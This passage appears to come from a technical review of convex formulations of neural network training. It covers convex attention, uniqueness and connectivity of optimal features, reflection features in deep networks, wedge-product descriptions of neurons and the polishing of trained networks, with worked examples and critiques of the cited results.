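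Correlations between features also affect the solution. If the features fall into groups that are uncorrelated within every training input, the program splits by group and Z has no entries linking different groups. Sahiner and colleagues describe this in their abstract as clustering tokens, but the matrix involved, EᵀE, measures correlations between features.

Replacing σ with a ReLU brings back activation patterns. Each pattern records which pairs of tokens have a positive score, so a pattern over n inputs of s tokens each has ns² entries, and the rank in the bound on the number of patterns can be as high as d². For 100 inputs with five tokens and two features, the bound is 5.2 billion patterns, compared with 200 for a two-layer network on 100 examples with two features. Each pattern has its own Z, penalized by a nuclear norm restricted to heads in the pattern's cone. The same penalty made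 two-layer networks with several outputs difficult. In their experiments, Sahiner and colleagues avoid it by using gated ReLUs, for which the ordinary nuclear norm is enough. They also derive convex forms for two alternatives to attention, the MLP-Mixer and the Fourier neural operator.

In 2022, researchers tested these blocks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, by training one convex block on top of a frozen image model.

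| Block | Linear | Gated ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| Two-layer network | 66.0% | 73.1% |

Attention beat the two-layer network by 1.7 points with gated ReLUs, and the MLP-Mixer beat both. The comparison covers only convex models, so it does not show whether ordinary training of the same blocks would have done better. The frozen model, gMLP, does not use standard attention.

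### The distance to a deployed transformer

Sahiner and colleagues call a direct convex analysis of softmax intractable. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Doubling scores of 1 and 0 changes the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12, so scaling A_j does not scale the output by the same factor. This rules out the balancing step. Softmax is also curved everywhere, so no finite set of patterns makes it linear.

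Layer normalization causes a different problem because it rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The weights of a layer that feeds directly into it can shrink without changing the result, so weight decay on those weights no longer measures how much the layer contributes. Sahiner and colleagues cite a convex form for networks with batch normalization, but batch normalization computes its scale across a batch of examples instead of within a token.

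A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Around a single block this causes no difficulty, because it only shifts the predictions by a known amount. When blocks are stacked, the second block's input depends on the first block's weights, so the shift is no longer known in advance. Ergen and Pilanci present residual networks as a special case of parallel networks, but their construction requires some weights to be identity matrices and others to be the same in both subnetworks. The convex program doesn't impose these constraints, so its optimum need not be a residual network.

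The largest difference between the networks this theory covers and the transformers used in practice is depth. The attention theorems cover one block, and Sahiner and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work. The results for deeper ReLU networks assume a sum of separate narrow subnetworks trained with path regularization. Transformers don't have that structure, and engineers train them with weight decay instead. Ergen and Pilanci conjecture that weight decay may be the wrong penalty for deep ReLU networks, which would explain why the theory fits it badly.

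Feng and Pilanci's COALA avoids all of these obstacles by keeping the transformer frozen, much as Sahiner and colleagues did with their image model.

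## Whether the set of learned features is finite and unique

Two optimal networks can contain different neurons, but the neurons' directions all come from the same finite list. With a strictly convex loss, such as squared loss, the dual solution allows one direction for each activation pattern and output sign. Optimal networks differ only in how much of each direction they use. Mishkin and Pilanci derived this description, and *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) showed how the dual solution determines the list.

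### One direction per pattern and sign

The proof takes two optimal solutions of the convex program, with vectors v_i, u_i and v′_i, u′_i, and forms a third from the averages (v_i + v′_i)/2 and (u_i + u′_i)/2. Each average stays in its cone because the cones are convex. By the triangle inequality, the penalty of the third solution is at most the average of the other two penalties. If the loss is strictly convex, the two original solutions must also make the same predictions on the training data. Otherwise, the third solution's loss would be lower than the average of their losses, and its objective would be below the optimum.

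All three solutions therefore have the same loss and the same penalty. As in the merging argument, v_i and v′_i must then point in the same direction whenever both are nonzero. So the two directions per cone that merging allows are the same for all optimal networks.

The dual variable ν identifies the directions that neurons can have in an optimal network. For the pattern D_i and a positive output weight, the direction is the unit vector w in the cone K_i at which ν·D_i X w reaches its limit β. At most one unit vector in K_i can reach β. If two did, their midpoint would also give β but have length less than one, and scaling it to unit length would push the product above β, violating the dual constraint. If no unit vector in K_i reaches β, no optimal network has a neuron with this pattern and a positive output weight.

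Let w_1, …, w_K be the unit vectors that reach the limit, and let q_k be the column (Xw_k)_+, with a minus sign if the output weight is negative. An optimal network uses an amount c_k ≥ 0 of each direction, where a neuron (w, α) adds ‖w‖|α| to the amount of its direction. The amounts have to reproduce the optimal predictions ŷ:

c_1 q_1 + … + c_K q_K = ŷ

Conversely, any non-negative amounts that satisfy this equation are optimal. Multiplying both sides by ν gives β(c_1 + … + c_K) = ν·ŷ, because ν·q_k = β for every k. All such amounts therefore have the same penalty as well as the same loss. They form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, which Kim and colleagues call the optimal polytope.

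The list of possible directions is less specific for networks with several outputs, because the dual problem can allow a whole set of directions for one activation pattern. For parallel three-layer networks with a cubic penalty on the weights, Kim and colleagues prove that the first-layer directions again form a finite set.

### Two data points and three features

A small example from the same paper shows how much the amounts can vary. The training data are two points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1. Each neuron computes max(0, ax + b), where b is a bias. Weight decay penalizes b as well as the other weights, and β = 0.1. The optimal prediction is 0.95 at both points, so ν = (0.05, 0.05), and three directions (a, b) reach the limit.

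| Feature | Direction (a, b) | Outputs on the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Rising ramp | (0.87, 0.5) | 0, 2 |
| Falling ramp | (−0.87, 0.5) | 2, 0 |

To predict 0.95 on both examples, a network must use the two ramps in equal amounts, and the amount of the constant plus twice the amount of either ramp must equal 0.95. The polytope is therefore a line segment. One end is a network with a single neuron that outputs 0.95 everywhere, and the other is a network with two ramps in amounts of 0.475 each. Every network on the segment has the optimal objective of 0.0975.

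These networks make different predictions away from the training data. At x = 0, the constant network predicts 0.95 and the two ramps predict 0.475. At x = 10, they predict 0.95 and 4.35. Someone inspecting the constant network would conclude that the input doesn't matter, but would conclude from the two ramps that the output grows with distance from zero.

### Stationary points

Gradient descent may stop at a stationary point that is not an optimum. Wang and colleagues showed that a network at a stationary point solves a sampled program, which is the convex program restricted to the patterns of the network's own neurons. There are finitely many sampled programs, and each allows one direction per pattern and sign. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that the neuron directions across all stationary points form a finite set.

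Simple arithmetic shows how weak "finite" is here. There are 2^P ways to choose a subset of the P patterns, and a subset of k patterns allows up to 2k directions. Adding these up over all subsets gives at most

P · 2^P

directions. For 100 examples of rank 3, P can be as large as 9,902, and the bound is about 10^2985. A network with ten neurons uses at most ten patterns, which lowers the bound to about 5 × 10³⁴. If there really were that many directions, spread evenly over the sphere, neighbouring ones would be too close for ordinary double-precision arithmetic to tell apart. Many subsets will share directions, so the true number may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

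Mishkin and Pilanci go further and describe the stationary points as exactly the optima of the sampled programs. This is not quite right, because when an optimum lies at the edge of its cone, crossing into a cone outside the sample may lower the objective. For example, suppose the training examples are (1, −1) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 0, and we sample only the pattern in which both are active. At β = 0.1 the sampled optimum is v = (0.9, 0). A neuron in a ReLU network can do better by tilting towards (1, −1), which raises its output on the first example and leaves the second at zero. Some stationary points are also not optima of any sampled program, because the formal definition includes some points on the boundary between two cones where the objective falls on both sides. Covering these points requires adding the flat cones that the usual list omits, but the list remains finite.

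### A test for uniqueness

If the columns q_1, …, q_K are linearly independent, only one set of amounts can reproduce ŷ, so the convex program has a single solution. The optimal network is then unique up to reordering its neurons and splitting a neuron into several that point the same way. Mishkin and Pilanci call such a network p-unique.

The test fails in the two-point example because the constant's column (1, 1) is half the sum of the ramps' columns. But dependent columns do not prove that several solutions exist, since the dependence may involve directions that no optimal network uses. The solution is unique exactly when the columns of the directions used by at least one optimal network are linearly independent.

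We also have to remove duplicates before applying the test, because the program lists a direction on the boundary between two cones under both patterns. For example, with the points (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0), the direction (0,1) belongs to the cones of both (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). Moving an amount from one pattern to the other changes the convex solution but not the network.

The tie in the two-point example depends on the exact inputs. The optimal network is unique both at x = ±1.7, where only the constant reaches the limit, and at x = ±1.8, where only the two ramps do, but the two networks have entirely different features. Kim and colleagues conjecture that ties of this kind have probability zero when the data come from a continuous distribution. They also cite a 2024 proof by Nakhleh and colleagues that a related problem with several outputs almost surely has a unique solution.

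Mishkin and Pilanci prove almost-sure uniqueness for a sampled program under stronger conditions. The inputs must come from a continuous distribution, no pattern may reach the limit with both signs, and each sampled pattern must have at least as many active examples as the number of sampled patterns multiplied by the input dimension. With 100 patterns and ten input dimensions, each pattern needs at least 1,000 active examples. The full program has far too many patterns to meet this last condition.

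Even when the optimal network is unique, a network with different features can be nearly optimal. For example, at x = ±1.7, the best network with two ramps has an objective of 0.0988, 1.4% above the optimum of 0.0975. It is also a stationary point for a network with two neurons, so gradient descent can stop there. Training until the objective is within 2% of the optimum could therefore produce either set of features.

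### Minimal networks and pruning

The simplest optimal networks are the minimal ones. Their neurons' output columns are linearly independent, so no neuron becomes unnecessary when the others are reweighted. Mishkin and Pilanci prove that the minimal networks are exactly the vertices of the optimal polytope. Each is the only optimal network that uses its set of features. In the two-point example, the minimal networks are the two ends of the segment.

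Their pruning algorithm turns any optimal network into a minimal one. It repeats the step used to prove that n neurons are enough, removing one neuron at a time until the output columns are linearly independent. For a network with l active neurons, this takes on the order of n³l + nd operations. It works directly on the network's outputs and does not require solving the convex program.

A minimal network is not necessarily the smallest, though. Suppose we start from the middle of the segment, with 0.475 of the constant and 0.2375 of each ramp. The only linear dependence is that the constant's contribution equals the sum of the ramps' contributions. Shifting one way removes both ramps and leaves one neuron. Shifting the other way removes the constant and leaves two neurons, and the algorithm stops there because their columns are independent. Mishkin and Pilanci introduce minimal models as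 the smallest-width optimal networks, but this holds only under an extra condition on the data. The slides for Mishkin's doctoral defence, *Convex Analysis of Non-Convex Neural Networks*, give a more careful statement, that every minimal model has at most n neurons and the smallest has exactly m*.

Kim and colleagues suggest finding the smallest network by trying every subset of the directions that reach the limit, starting with single directions. This always works, but the number of subsets grows very quickly with the number of directions. With 40 such directions, there are about 138 billion subsets of size 20.

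In 2023, Mishkin and Pilanci also used the algorithm to shrink networks below the minimal size, where removing a neuron has to change the predictions. From that point on, they used a least-squares fit to adjust the remaining neurons to compensate for each one removed. On five UCI data sets, the resulting networks had better test accuracy than networks pruned at random, by weight size or by gradient size. On one data set, the method beat pruning by weight size by about 40 points. The competing methods did not adjust the remaining weights, so much of this advantage may come from the adjustment rather than from the choice of neurons.

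### The staircase of connectivity

The polytope describes the amounts, but gradient descent changes the weights, and the network's width limits which points of the polytope it can represent. Mishkin notes that his earlier work with Pilanci assumed a width of at least P, the number of patterns. Kim and colleagues study smaller widths. They call two optimal networks connected if we can continuously change the weights of one into those of the other while keeping the network optimal.

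The critical width m* is the number of neurons in the smallest minimal network, and the width M* is the number in the largest. In the two-point example, m* = 1 and M* = 2.

| Width m | Optimal weight settings | In the two-point example |
|---|---|---|
| m* | Finitely many, none connected | m = 1: one constant neuron |
| m* + 1 or more | Some are connected | m = 2: the constant neuron can split in two |
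| M* | At least one is isolated | m = 2: the network with two ramps |
| M* + 1 or more | None is isolated, and every network is connected to its own reorderings | m = 3 |
| The smaller of m* + M* and n + 1, or more | All are connected | m = 3: the constant can shrink while the ramps grow |

Kim and colleagues call this the staircase of connectivity. A spare neuron makes most of the steps possible. If one neuron's weights are zero, we can gradually move another neuron's weights into its place, then move a third neuron's weights into the place this frees, and so reorder all the neurons without changing the network's outputs.

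At a width of n + 1, there is also a path from any starting weights to any optimal network along which the objective never increases. This helps explain why wide networks are easier to train, although gradient descent may not follow such a path.

The optimal weights can form a connected set even when the features are unique. If the convex program has only one solution, a wide network still has a continuous family of optimal weights, but they differ only by splitting and reordering neurons. If the polytope of solutions contains more than one point, the connected set includes networks with different features. The noise from small random batches can then move a network from one set of features to another, because the training objective is equal for all of them.

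### When the learned function is unique

Networks with different neurons might still compute the same function. As β tends to zero, optimal networks approach minimum-norm interpolators, which fit the data exactly. According to Kim and colleagues, Boursier and Flammarion proved in 2023 that these interpolators all compute the same function if the data have one input, the penalty includes the biases, and the network has a free skip connection, which is an unpenalized linear term a·x + b added to the output. Under further assumptions on the data, this function also has the fewest kinks.

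Uniqueness can fail if the penalty leaves out the biases. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Hanin that describes all the optimal functions in this case. Take x = 0, 1, 2, 3 with targets 0, 0, 1, 3. Both of these functions fit the data exactly:

2 max(0, x − 1.5)
max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

If the biases are not penalized, both functions have a penalty Σ‖w_j‖|α_j| of 2, which is the minimum because the slope has to rise from 0 to 2. They still differ at x = 1.5, where their values are 0 and 0.5. If the biases are penalized too, the penalties become about 3.61 and 3.65, and the function with a single kink has the smaller one.

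Removing the skip connection brings back the tie in the two-point example. As β tends to zero, the constant network outputs 1 everywhere, the two ramps have amounts of 0.5 each, and the total amount is 1 for both networks. A skip connection would supply the constant without a penalty, so no neurons would be needed. For any number of examples greater than one, Kim and colleagues construct infinitely many data sets with a continuous family of optimal functions. Earlier experiments had suggested that the skip connection makes no difference to the solution, but in theory it can affect whether the solution is unique.

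With two inputs, even an unpenalized skip connection does not guarantee a unique optimal network. In one counterexample, three training points are equally spaced around the unit circle, starting at (1, 0), each has target 1, and the network has no biases. One optimal network has three neurons, each pointing at one training point, in amounts of 1. Another has the direction (1, 0) in an amount of 1 and the direction (−1, 0) in an amount of 2. Both have a penalty of 3, and the dual solution ν = (1, 1, 1) shows that no network that fits the targets has a smaller penalty, with or without the skip connection. At the new point (0, 1), the first network predicts 0.87 and the second predicts 0.

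Kim and colleagues prove that uniqueness can also fail when a network has two inputs and penalized biases. They list a bias among the conditions for uniqueness, but their counterexample without a bias also has two inputs, so it changes two conditions at once. With one input and no bias, a network's function has one slope on each side of zero. Examples on both sides determine both slopes, and if all the examples are on one side, the free linear term fits them alone. The function is therefore unique even without a bias, but any biases the network does have must be penalized.

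### Test accuracy across optimal networks

In a 2023 experiment, Mishkin and Pilanci measured how much these differences matter on ten binary classification data sets from the UCI repository. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on each data set, then searched the set of optimal networks in four ways. All the networks they found for a given data set have the same training objective and the same sum of squared weights.

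The "spread out" network minimizes the sum of the fourth powers of the weight lengths, which favours many features in small amounts. In the two-point example, it would use 0.32 of each of the three features. The "vertex" network is roughly the opposite extreme. The last two are the optimal networks with the lowest squared error on the validation data and the test data, respectively. The table gives the median test accuracy of each network and the gap between the best and the worst.

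| Data set | Spread out | Vertex | Best on validation data | Best on test data | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fertility | 66% | 69% | 65% | 64% | 5 |
| heart-hungarian | 75% | 75% | 71% | 85% | 14 |
| mammographic | 77% | 77% | 57% | 78% | 21 |
| monks-1 | 67% | 66% | 49% | 57% | 17 |
| planning | 53% | 52% | 53% | 70% | 17 |
| spectf | 64% | 64% | 56% | 58% | 8 |
| horse-colic | 75% | 59% | 74% | 85% | 26 |
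| ilpd-indian | 59% | 59% | 53% | 72% | 19 |
| parkinsons | 74% | 74% | 65% | 88% | 23 |
| pima | 68% | 68% | 68% | 87% | 20 |

The gaps range from 5 to 26 points. Eight of the ten are at least 10 points, although the paper's text says nine. Mishkin and Pilanci conclude that the training objective is "badly under-determined even for shallow neural networks", so the choice among optimal networks depends on the optimizer.

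However, these gaps come from four deliberate searches, one of which used the test labels. Without that search, the gaps range from 0 to 20 points, and only three are above 10. The gaps also don't measure how much ordinary training runs would differ. Data sets like these have too many patterns to list in full, so the networks are presumably optimal only for a sample of patterns.

Using the validation data to choose the network gave lower test accuracy than the spread-out network on eight data sets and the same accuracy on two. The validation sets may have been too small, and a network with a lower squared error doesn't always classify more examples correctly.

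Kim and colleagues later checked on toy problems whether ordinary training reaches different optimal networks. They ran gradient descent from several random initializations on the two-point example and on a five-point example. Some runs got stuck at local minima, and the others reached different optimal networks that computed visibly different functions.

### Reading features off one network

A single trained network therefore shows one selection from the list of possible features, and other selections may be just as good. The amounts of the features in an optimal network satisfy linear equations and inequalities, so finding the smallest and largest possible amount of a feature is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well. If the smallest amount is above zero, every optimal network contains the feature; otherwise, some optimal network omits it.

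Kim and colleagues give a five-point example with penalized biases, no skip connection, and one-dimensional inputs of about 1.73, −0.77, −1.30, −2.41 and −7.60. Six directions reach the limit, one more than the number of examples. The optimal networks form a line segment, and the network at one end has three neurons while the network at the other has five. The amounts add up to 60 in every optimal network.

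| Direction (a, b) | Amount with three neurons | Amount with five neurons | In every optimal network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.87, 0.5) | 20 | 9.2 | Yes |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 20.0 | No |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 20 | 0 | No |
| (0.26, 0.97) | 0 | 20.0 | No |
| (0, 1) | 20 | 9.2 | Yes |
| (−0.87, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | No |

Only two of the six features occur in every optimal network, and even their amounts can vary by a factor of two. In the three-neuron network, (0.5, 0.87) is as prominent as the other two, so inspecting that network alone would not reveal that some optimal networks lack it.

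This analysis requires an accurate ν and a complete list of the directions that reach the limit, which requires a complete list of the patterns. With only a sample of patterns, it shows which features are necessary within that sample. Training the same network several times is a check that takes less computation. Researchers face the same problem with sparse autoencoders, where repeated runs can produce different features. If two runs both reach the optimum and a feature appears in only one of them, the feature is optional. A feature that appears in every run may still be optional, because the optimizer may reach the same part of the polytope each time.

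## What the optimal features look like in terms of the training data

The directions an optimal network can use depend on the dual solution ν, and therefore on the targets. In some settings, though, researchers can list every candidate neuron from the training inputs alone. Each candidate becomes active at a boundary that passes through particular training examples, so those examples identify the neuron.

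### One input and a free bias

*A Library of Mirrors* (Zeger, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with a two-layer ReLU network with a single input x. Each neuron has a bias, the output has a constant term, and weight decay applies to neither. After balancing, a neuron is an output weight times a hinge, either (x − c)_+ or (c − x)_+. The hinge is zero on one side of the kink c and has slope 1 or −1 on the other.

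Zeger and colleagues prove that an optimal network needs kinks only at the training inputs x_1, …, x_n. Training then becomes an ordinary lasso with 2n candidate columns. For example i, the entries are (x_i − x_j)_+ for the rising hinge at x_j and (x_j − x_i)_+ for the falling one. With the inputs 0, 1 and 3, the candidates are:

| Candidate | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
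| (x − 0)_+ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (x − 1)_+ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (x − 3)_+ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0 − x)_+ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1 − x)_+ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (3 − x)_+ | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Two of the six are zero on all the data, which leaves four. This lasso optimizes only the weight on each column, while the general convex program also optimizes a direction inside each cone.

To see why the kinks can sit on data points, take a hinge whose kink c lies between two neighbouring inputs, with c = (1 − λ)x_j + λx_(j+1). On every training example,

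(x − c)_+ = (1 − λ)(x − x_j)_+ + λ(x − x_(j+1))_+

The amounts of the two hinges on the right add up to 1, the same as the original, so the swap changes neither the loss nor the penalty. If the kink lies outside the range of the data, the hinge is either zero on all the examples or a straight line across them. If it is a straight line, a hinge at the nearest end of the data gives the same line up to a constant, which the free constant absorbs.

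The swap can change the function between the data points, so the theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal network has all its kinks at data points. Setting λ = ½ in this equation and doubling both sides gives the two functions that tied in the earlier example with four data points. Penalizing the biases broke that tie, but in favour of the function with its kink off the data.

Suppose the targets at 0, 1 and 3 are 0, 0 and 2, and β = 0.1. The lasso solution is

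f(x) = 0.05 (x − 0)_+ + 0.9 (x − 1)_+

with the residual ν = (0, −0.05, 0.05). Even here, the examples that identify the neurons are not unique. The rising hinge at 0 and the falling hinge at 3 add up to 3 on every example, so 0.15 − 0.05(3 − x)_+ can replace the first term at no cost. The same swap works for the smallest and largest inputs of any data set. It exchanges a neuron with its kink at the first example for one with its kink at the last, and it changes the prediction at x = 5 from 3.85 to 3.75.

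In a 2024 experiment, Zeger and colleagues used this kind of lasso to train a network of absolute-value neurons that predicts the next minute's Bitcoin price from the current one. It reached a lower loss on both training and test data than a network trained with SGD, and both networks beat a linear model. The stock-exchange forecasts in Zeger and Pilanci's 2026 survey gave a similar result with 15 inputs.

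### Depth adds mirror images

With more layers, kinks can also appear where there is no training example. The effect is simplest for neurons that output |z| instead of max(0, z). Zeger and colleagues study parallel networks whose subnetworks have one such neuron per layer. Their three-layer candidates include

| |x − x_j| − |x_k − x_j| |

for every pair of training inputs x_j and x_k. For x_j = 1 and x_k = 0 this is ||x − 1| − 1|, which has kinks at 0, 1 and 2. The data contain 0 and 1 but not 2, which is the mirror image of 0 in 1. The second neuron has its kink where the first neuron's output equals 1, its value on the training input 0. Because the first neuron folds the line at 1, it also outputs 1 at x = 2, and a second kink appears there.

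ReLU networks need more width to produce reflection features. A single ReLU never takes the same non-zero value twice, so it cannot fold the line. Subnetworks with one ReLU per layer produce only hinges and capped hinges, which level off at a second data point, and layers beyond the third add no new features. With two ReLUs in the first layer, a subnetwork can form |x − 1| = (x − 1)_+ + (1 − x)_+, and the next layer can output (|x − 1| − 1)_+, with kinks at 0 and 2. Zeger and colleagues prove that the features of these wider subnetworks include reflections, but do not have a complete list of those features. Networks whose neurons output only a sign have no reflection features at any depth.

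With a fourth layer, features can have kinks at reflections of reflected training inputs. For absolute-value networks with L layers, the bound on the number of candidates grows like n^(L−1) 2^L L!, which for 100 examples is 480,000 at three layers and 384 million at four. In 2024, Zeger and colleagues also trained small networks of three to five layers using Adam and almost no weight decay (β = 10⁻⁷), and the fitted functions closely matched the lasso solutions. One four-layer network had a kink at 6, where there was no training example. Reflecting the training input 0 in −1 gives −2, and reflecting −2 in 2 gives 6.

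With several inputs, each kink becomes a flat boundary. For the training points (1, 0) and (2, 2), a first neuron could measure the distance from (1, 0) along the first coordinate. A second neuron with its kink at (2, 2) then has boundaries where the first coordinate is 2 and where it is 0. The boundary at 0 passes through (0, −2), the reflection of (2, 2) through (1, 0). *Black Boxes and Looking Glasses* (2024) traces such reflections through many layers. Its proof expresses the output of a deep unit as the distance between an earlier layer's output and a reflection of the values at that layer. The order of the reflection rises with the number of layers in between.

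Zeger and colleagues suggest that reflections help deep networks generalize by building in a geometric regularity. That holds only if the target function has the symmetry in question, and the training objective may not favour it. Suppose the targets at 0, 1 and 3 are 0, 1 and 1, and weight decay is very weak. These three functions fit the data exactly:

| Function | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|
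| ||x − 1| − 1| | 0 |
| ½|x| − ½|x − 1| + ½ | 1 |
| ||x − 2| − 2| | 2 |

The last one has its middle kink halfway between 1 and 3, which the three-layer list also allows. No candidate has a slope steeper than 1, so a rise of 1 between the inputs 0 and 1 needs a total amount of at least 1. All three functions attain this minimum, so a three-layer network can learn any of them. A two-layer network with its kinks on the data has to predict 1, because it is linear between 1 and 3.

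### Several inputs and the wedge product

Pilanci (2023), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, extends the hinges to two-layer networks with any number of inputs. The main tool is the wedge product, which for two vectors in the plane is the determinant of the 2-by-2 matrix with columns a and b:

a ∧ b = a_1 b_2 − a_2 b_1

The wedge product a ∧ b is the signed area of the parallelogram that a and b span, positive if the turn from a to b is counter-clockwise and negative if it is clockwise. The one-input hinge is a special case, because appending a 1 to each input for the bias gives (x_i, 1) ∧ (x_j, 1) = x_i − x_j.

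For two inputs and no bias, each training example x_j defines the candidate

(x ∧ x_j)_+ / ‖x_j‖

and a second one with the opposite sign. The wedge product is zero when x lies on the line through the origin and x_j, so this line is the neuron's boundary. Dividing the area of a parallelogram by the length of its base gives its height, so the neuron outputs the distance from x to the line, on one side only.

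If x_j = (2,2) in the data set with (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0), the wedge product for x = (1,0) is 1 × 2 − 0 × 2 = 2. Dividing by the length of (2,2), which is 2.83, gives an output of 0.71. The other two examples lie on the boundary, where the output is 0, so the candidate's column is 0, 0, 0.71. Its weight vector is (0.71, −0.71).

With a bias, the boundary does not have to pass through the origin, and two training examples determine it. For the boundary through (1,0) and (2,2), the output at (3,3) is the area of a parallelogram, 1, divided by the length of its base, 2.24, or about 0.45. For d-dimensional inputs, d − 1 examples determine the boundary without a bias and d examples determine it with one, and the output is a ratio of higher-dimensional volumes. If the data have rank r, r replaces d.

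A neuron therefore outputs zero on the examples that identify it. Pilanci contrasts this with the common view that a neuron points towards the inputs it detects. Interpretability researchers who follow that view describe a neuron by the examples that activate it most, which would be a different set of examples.

### Exact for one penalty, approximate for weight decay

This list is complete only for the ℓ1 version of the penalty, which replaces the length of each neuron's input-weight vector with the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The dual constraint involves the maximum of a linear function over the allowed weight vectors in each cone. Under the ℓ1 penalty, these vectors form a solid with flat sides, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, where d − 1 independent conditions of the form x_i·w = 0 or w_k = 0 hold. Ordinary weight decay gives the solid a curved side,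 and the maximum can lie anywhere on it.

The conditions w_k = 0 complicate the claim that training examples identify each neuron. Pilanci handles them by adding the coordinate vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), to the data. Suppose the targets for (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0) are 2, 3 and 1. A single neuron with weights (1, 0) fits them exactly. It is a valid ℓ1 candidate, but its boundary passes through the coordinate vector (0, 1) and no training example. The neuron ignores its second input, and that description may be easier to understand than a list of examples.

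Under ordinary weight decay, the same neuron is optimal in the limit of small β, but the wedge-product list does not contain it. The list can fit these targets only by combining (0, 1) with (0.71, −0.71), which raises the penalty by a factor of 2.41. Pilanci bounds this error in terms of ε, the largest distance between two weight vectors of length one that have the same activation pattern. If ε is below 1, the optimal value of the wedge-product lasso is at most 1/(1 − ε) times that of the training problem. It is therefore at most 11% higher for ε = 0.1 and at most twice as high for ε = 0.5. In the example, the cone of the pattern (1,1,1) spans 135 degrees, so ε is about 1.85 and the bound does not apply.

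The error can be large when there are few examples relative to the number of inputs. In the earlier case of 30 perpendicular examples with target 1, the optimal neuron is active on all 30. A wedge-product candidate must be perpendicular to 29 of them, so it can respond to only one. At β = 1, using such a neuron to fit one example increases the penalty by at least as much as it reduces the loss, so the best choice is a network that outputs zero. Its objective is 15, compared with the optimum of 4.98.

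For random normal inputs and neurons without a bias, Pilanci proves that ε is at most 9(d/n)^(1/4) with high probability, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples. When d is 100, the bound requires about 6.6 billion examples to guarantee that ε is at most 0.1. According to Pilanci, a finer analysis reduces the constant from 9 to 1, which would lower the number to one million.

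The proof of the extension to neurons with a bias has a gap because it treats the differences between one training point and all the others as independent, although they all contain that same point. With a million points in 100 dimensions, two neurons with perpendicular weight vectors can both have boundaries through a typical point and be active on all the other points, which makes the cones too wide for the guarantee.

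Pilanci (2025) writes in the ICLR abstract that wedge products of training samples give the optimal weights of deep ReLU networks under the "standard regularized loss". The standard choice of regularization is weight decay, for which the two-layer result is only approximate. In their survey, Zeger and Pilanci more carefully describe the result as exact for ℓ1 regularization and near-optimal for weight decay.

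### Wedge products in deeper layers

In a three-layer network with the ℓ1 penalty, a first-layer boundary can also run parallel to the line between two training points. For the points (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), Pilanci finds that a two-layer network without biases has two possible boundaries, the coordinate axes. A third layer adds the two diagonals. In later layers the formula uses the previous layer's outputs instead of the training examples, so a neuron there can be identified from the examples only through all the layers before it.

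For deep networks with weight decay, Pilanci states that wedge-product weights can match the optimal network's loss with a penalty at most 2/(1 − ε) times as large. Here ε must also bound the width of the cones in the hidden layers. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so if the next layer has no bias, all weight vectors with only positive entries are active on the same examples, those with at least one nonzero activation. Two such vectors can lie close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. So ε cannot be below 1 in a bias-free layer that receives the outputs of two or more ReLUs, and the guarantee never applies there.

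### Polishing a trained network

Pilanci also turned the formula into a procedure called polishing, which runs after ordinary training. For each neuron, it finds the r − 1 training examples with the smallest absolute weighted sums |x·w| and replaces the neuron's weight vector with one exactly perpendicular to them. It then refits the weights of the following layers.

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, Pilanci polished the first layer of a four-layer convolutional network that distinguishes aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR images. Average accuracy over five runs rose on training and test images. Polishing a two-layer network that predicts the next character in 650,000 characters of Wikipedia text also improved its predictions once the network was wide enough. On a two-dimensional spiral data set, polishing brought the objective much closer to the global optimum than SGD had.

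These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the wedge products. Polishing also refits the later weights by convex optimization, which was not done for the networks trained with AdamW. A fair control would refit the later weights and keep the first layer unchanged.

The experiments also do not show that ordinary training produces neurons of this form, because in a large data set every neuron has some examples close to its boundary. If the weighted sums of 10,000 examples follow a normal distribution, even a randomly chosen neuron has about 26 examples whose sums are within 0.003 standard deviations of zero. That is enough to polish a neuron with 27 inputs, such as a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image. Zeger and Pilanci's 2026 survey restates the theory, but its experiments concern forecasting and training speed.

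### Identifying a neuron by its examples

A person can use such a description when the network has one or two inputs. If the only input is a patient's age, one training example gives the age at which the neuron's contribution starts to change. With two inputs and a bias, two training examples define a line that a person can draw on a scatter plot.

The number of training examples needed to describe a neuron grows with the number of inputs. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so identifying one neuron without a bias would take 3,071 images, provided the data have full rank. Pilanci argues that the indices of these examples succinctly summarize the information in the weights. The indices take less storage than the weights, but recovering the neuron's boundary from them requires the training data and a computation that nobody can do by eye.

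The number of possible subsets also grows quickly. For 100 examples with ten inputs and no bias, there are 1.9 trillion ways to choose nine examples. Each subset gives two candidates, one for each side of the boundary, for a total of about 3.8 trillion. This is roughly equal to the bound on the number of activation patterns. The wedge-product lasso is simpler in form than the original convex program, with one fixed column per candidate and no cone constraints, but its list of candidates is no shorter. Pilanci proposes sampling the subsets and leaves the analysis of such methods to future work.

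The examples on a neuron's boundary also do not necessarily explain why the network learned that neuron. In the data set with inputs 0, 1 and 3 and targets 0, 0 and 2, the main neuron has its kink at 1. If the target at 3 changes from 2 to 0, the optimal network no longer contains that neuron, although the example at 1 is unchanged.

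## Checking whether a trained network's features are optimal or correct

A trained network's features are optimal if no other network has a lower training objective, and correct if they match the process that generated the targets. Researchers can use duality to test optimality without knowing where the data came from. They can test correctness only when they know that process, usually because they built it themselves.

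### A lower bound from the residual

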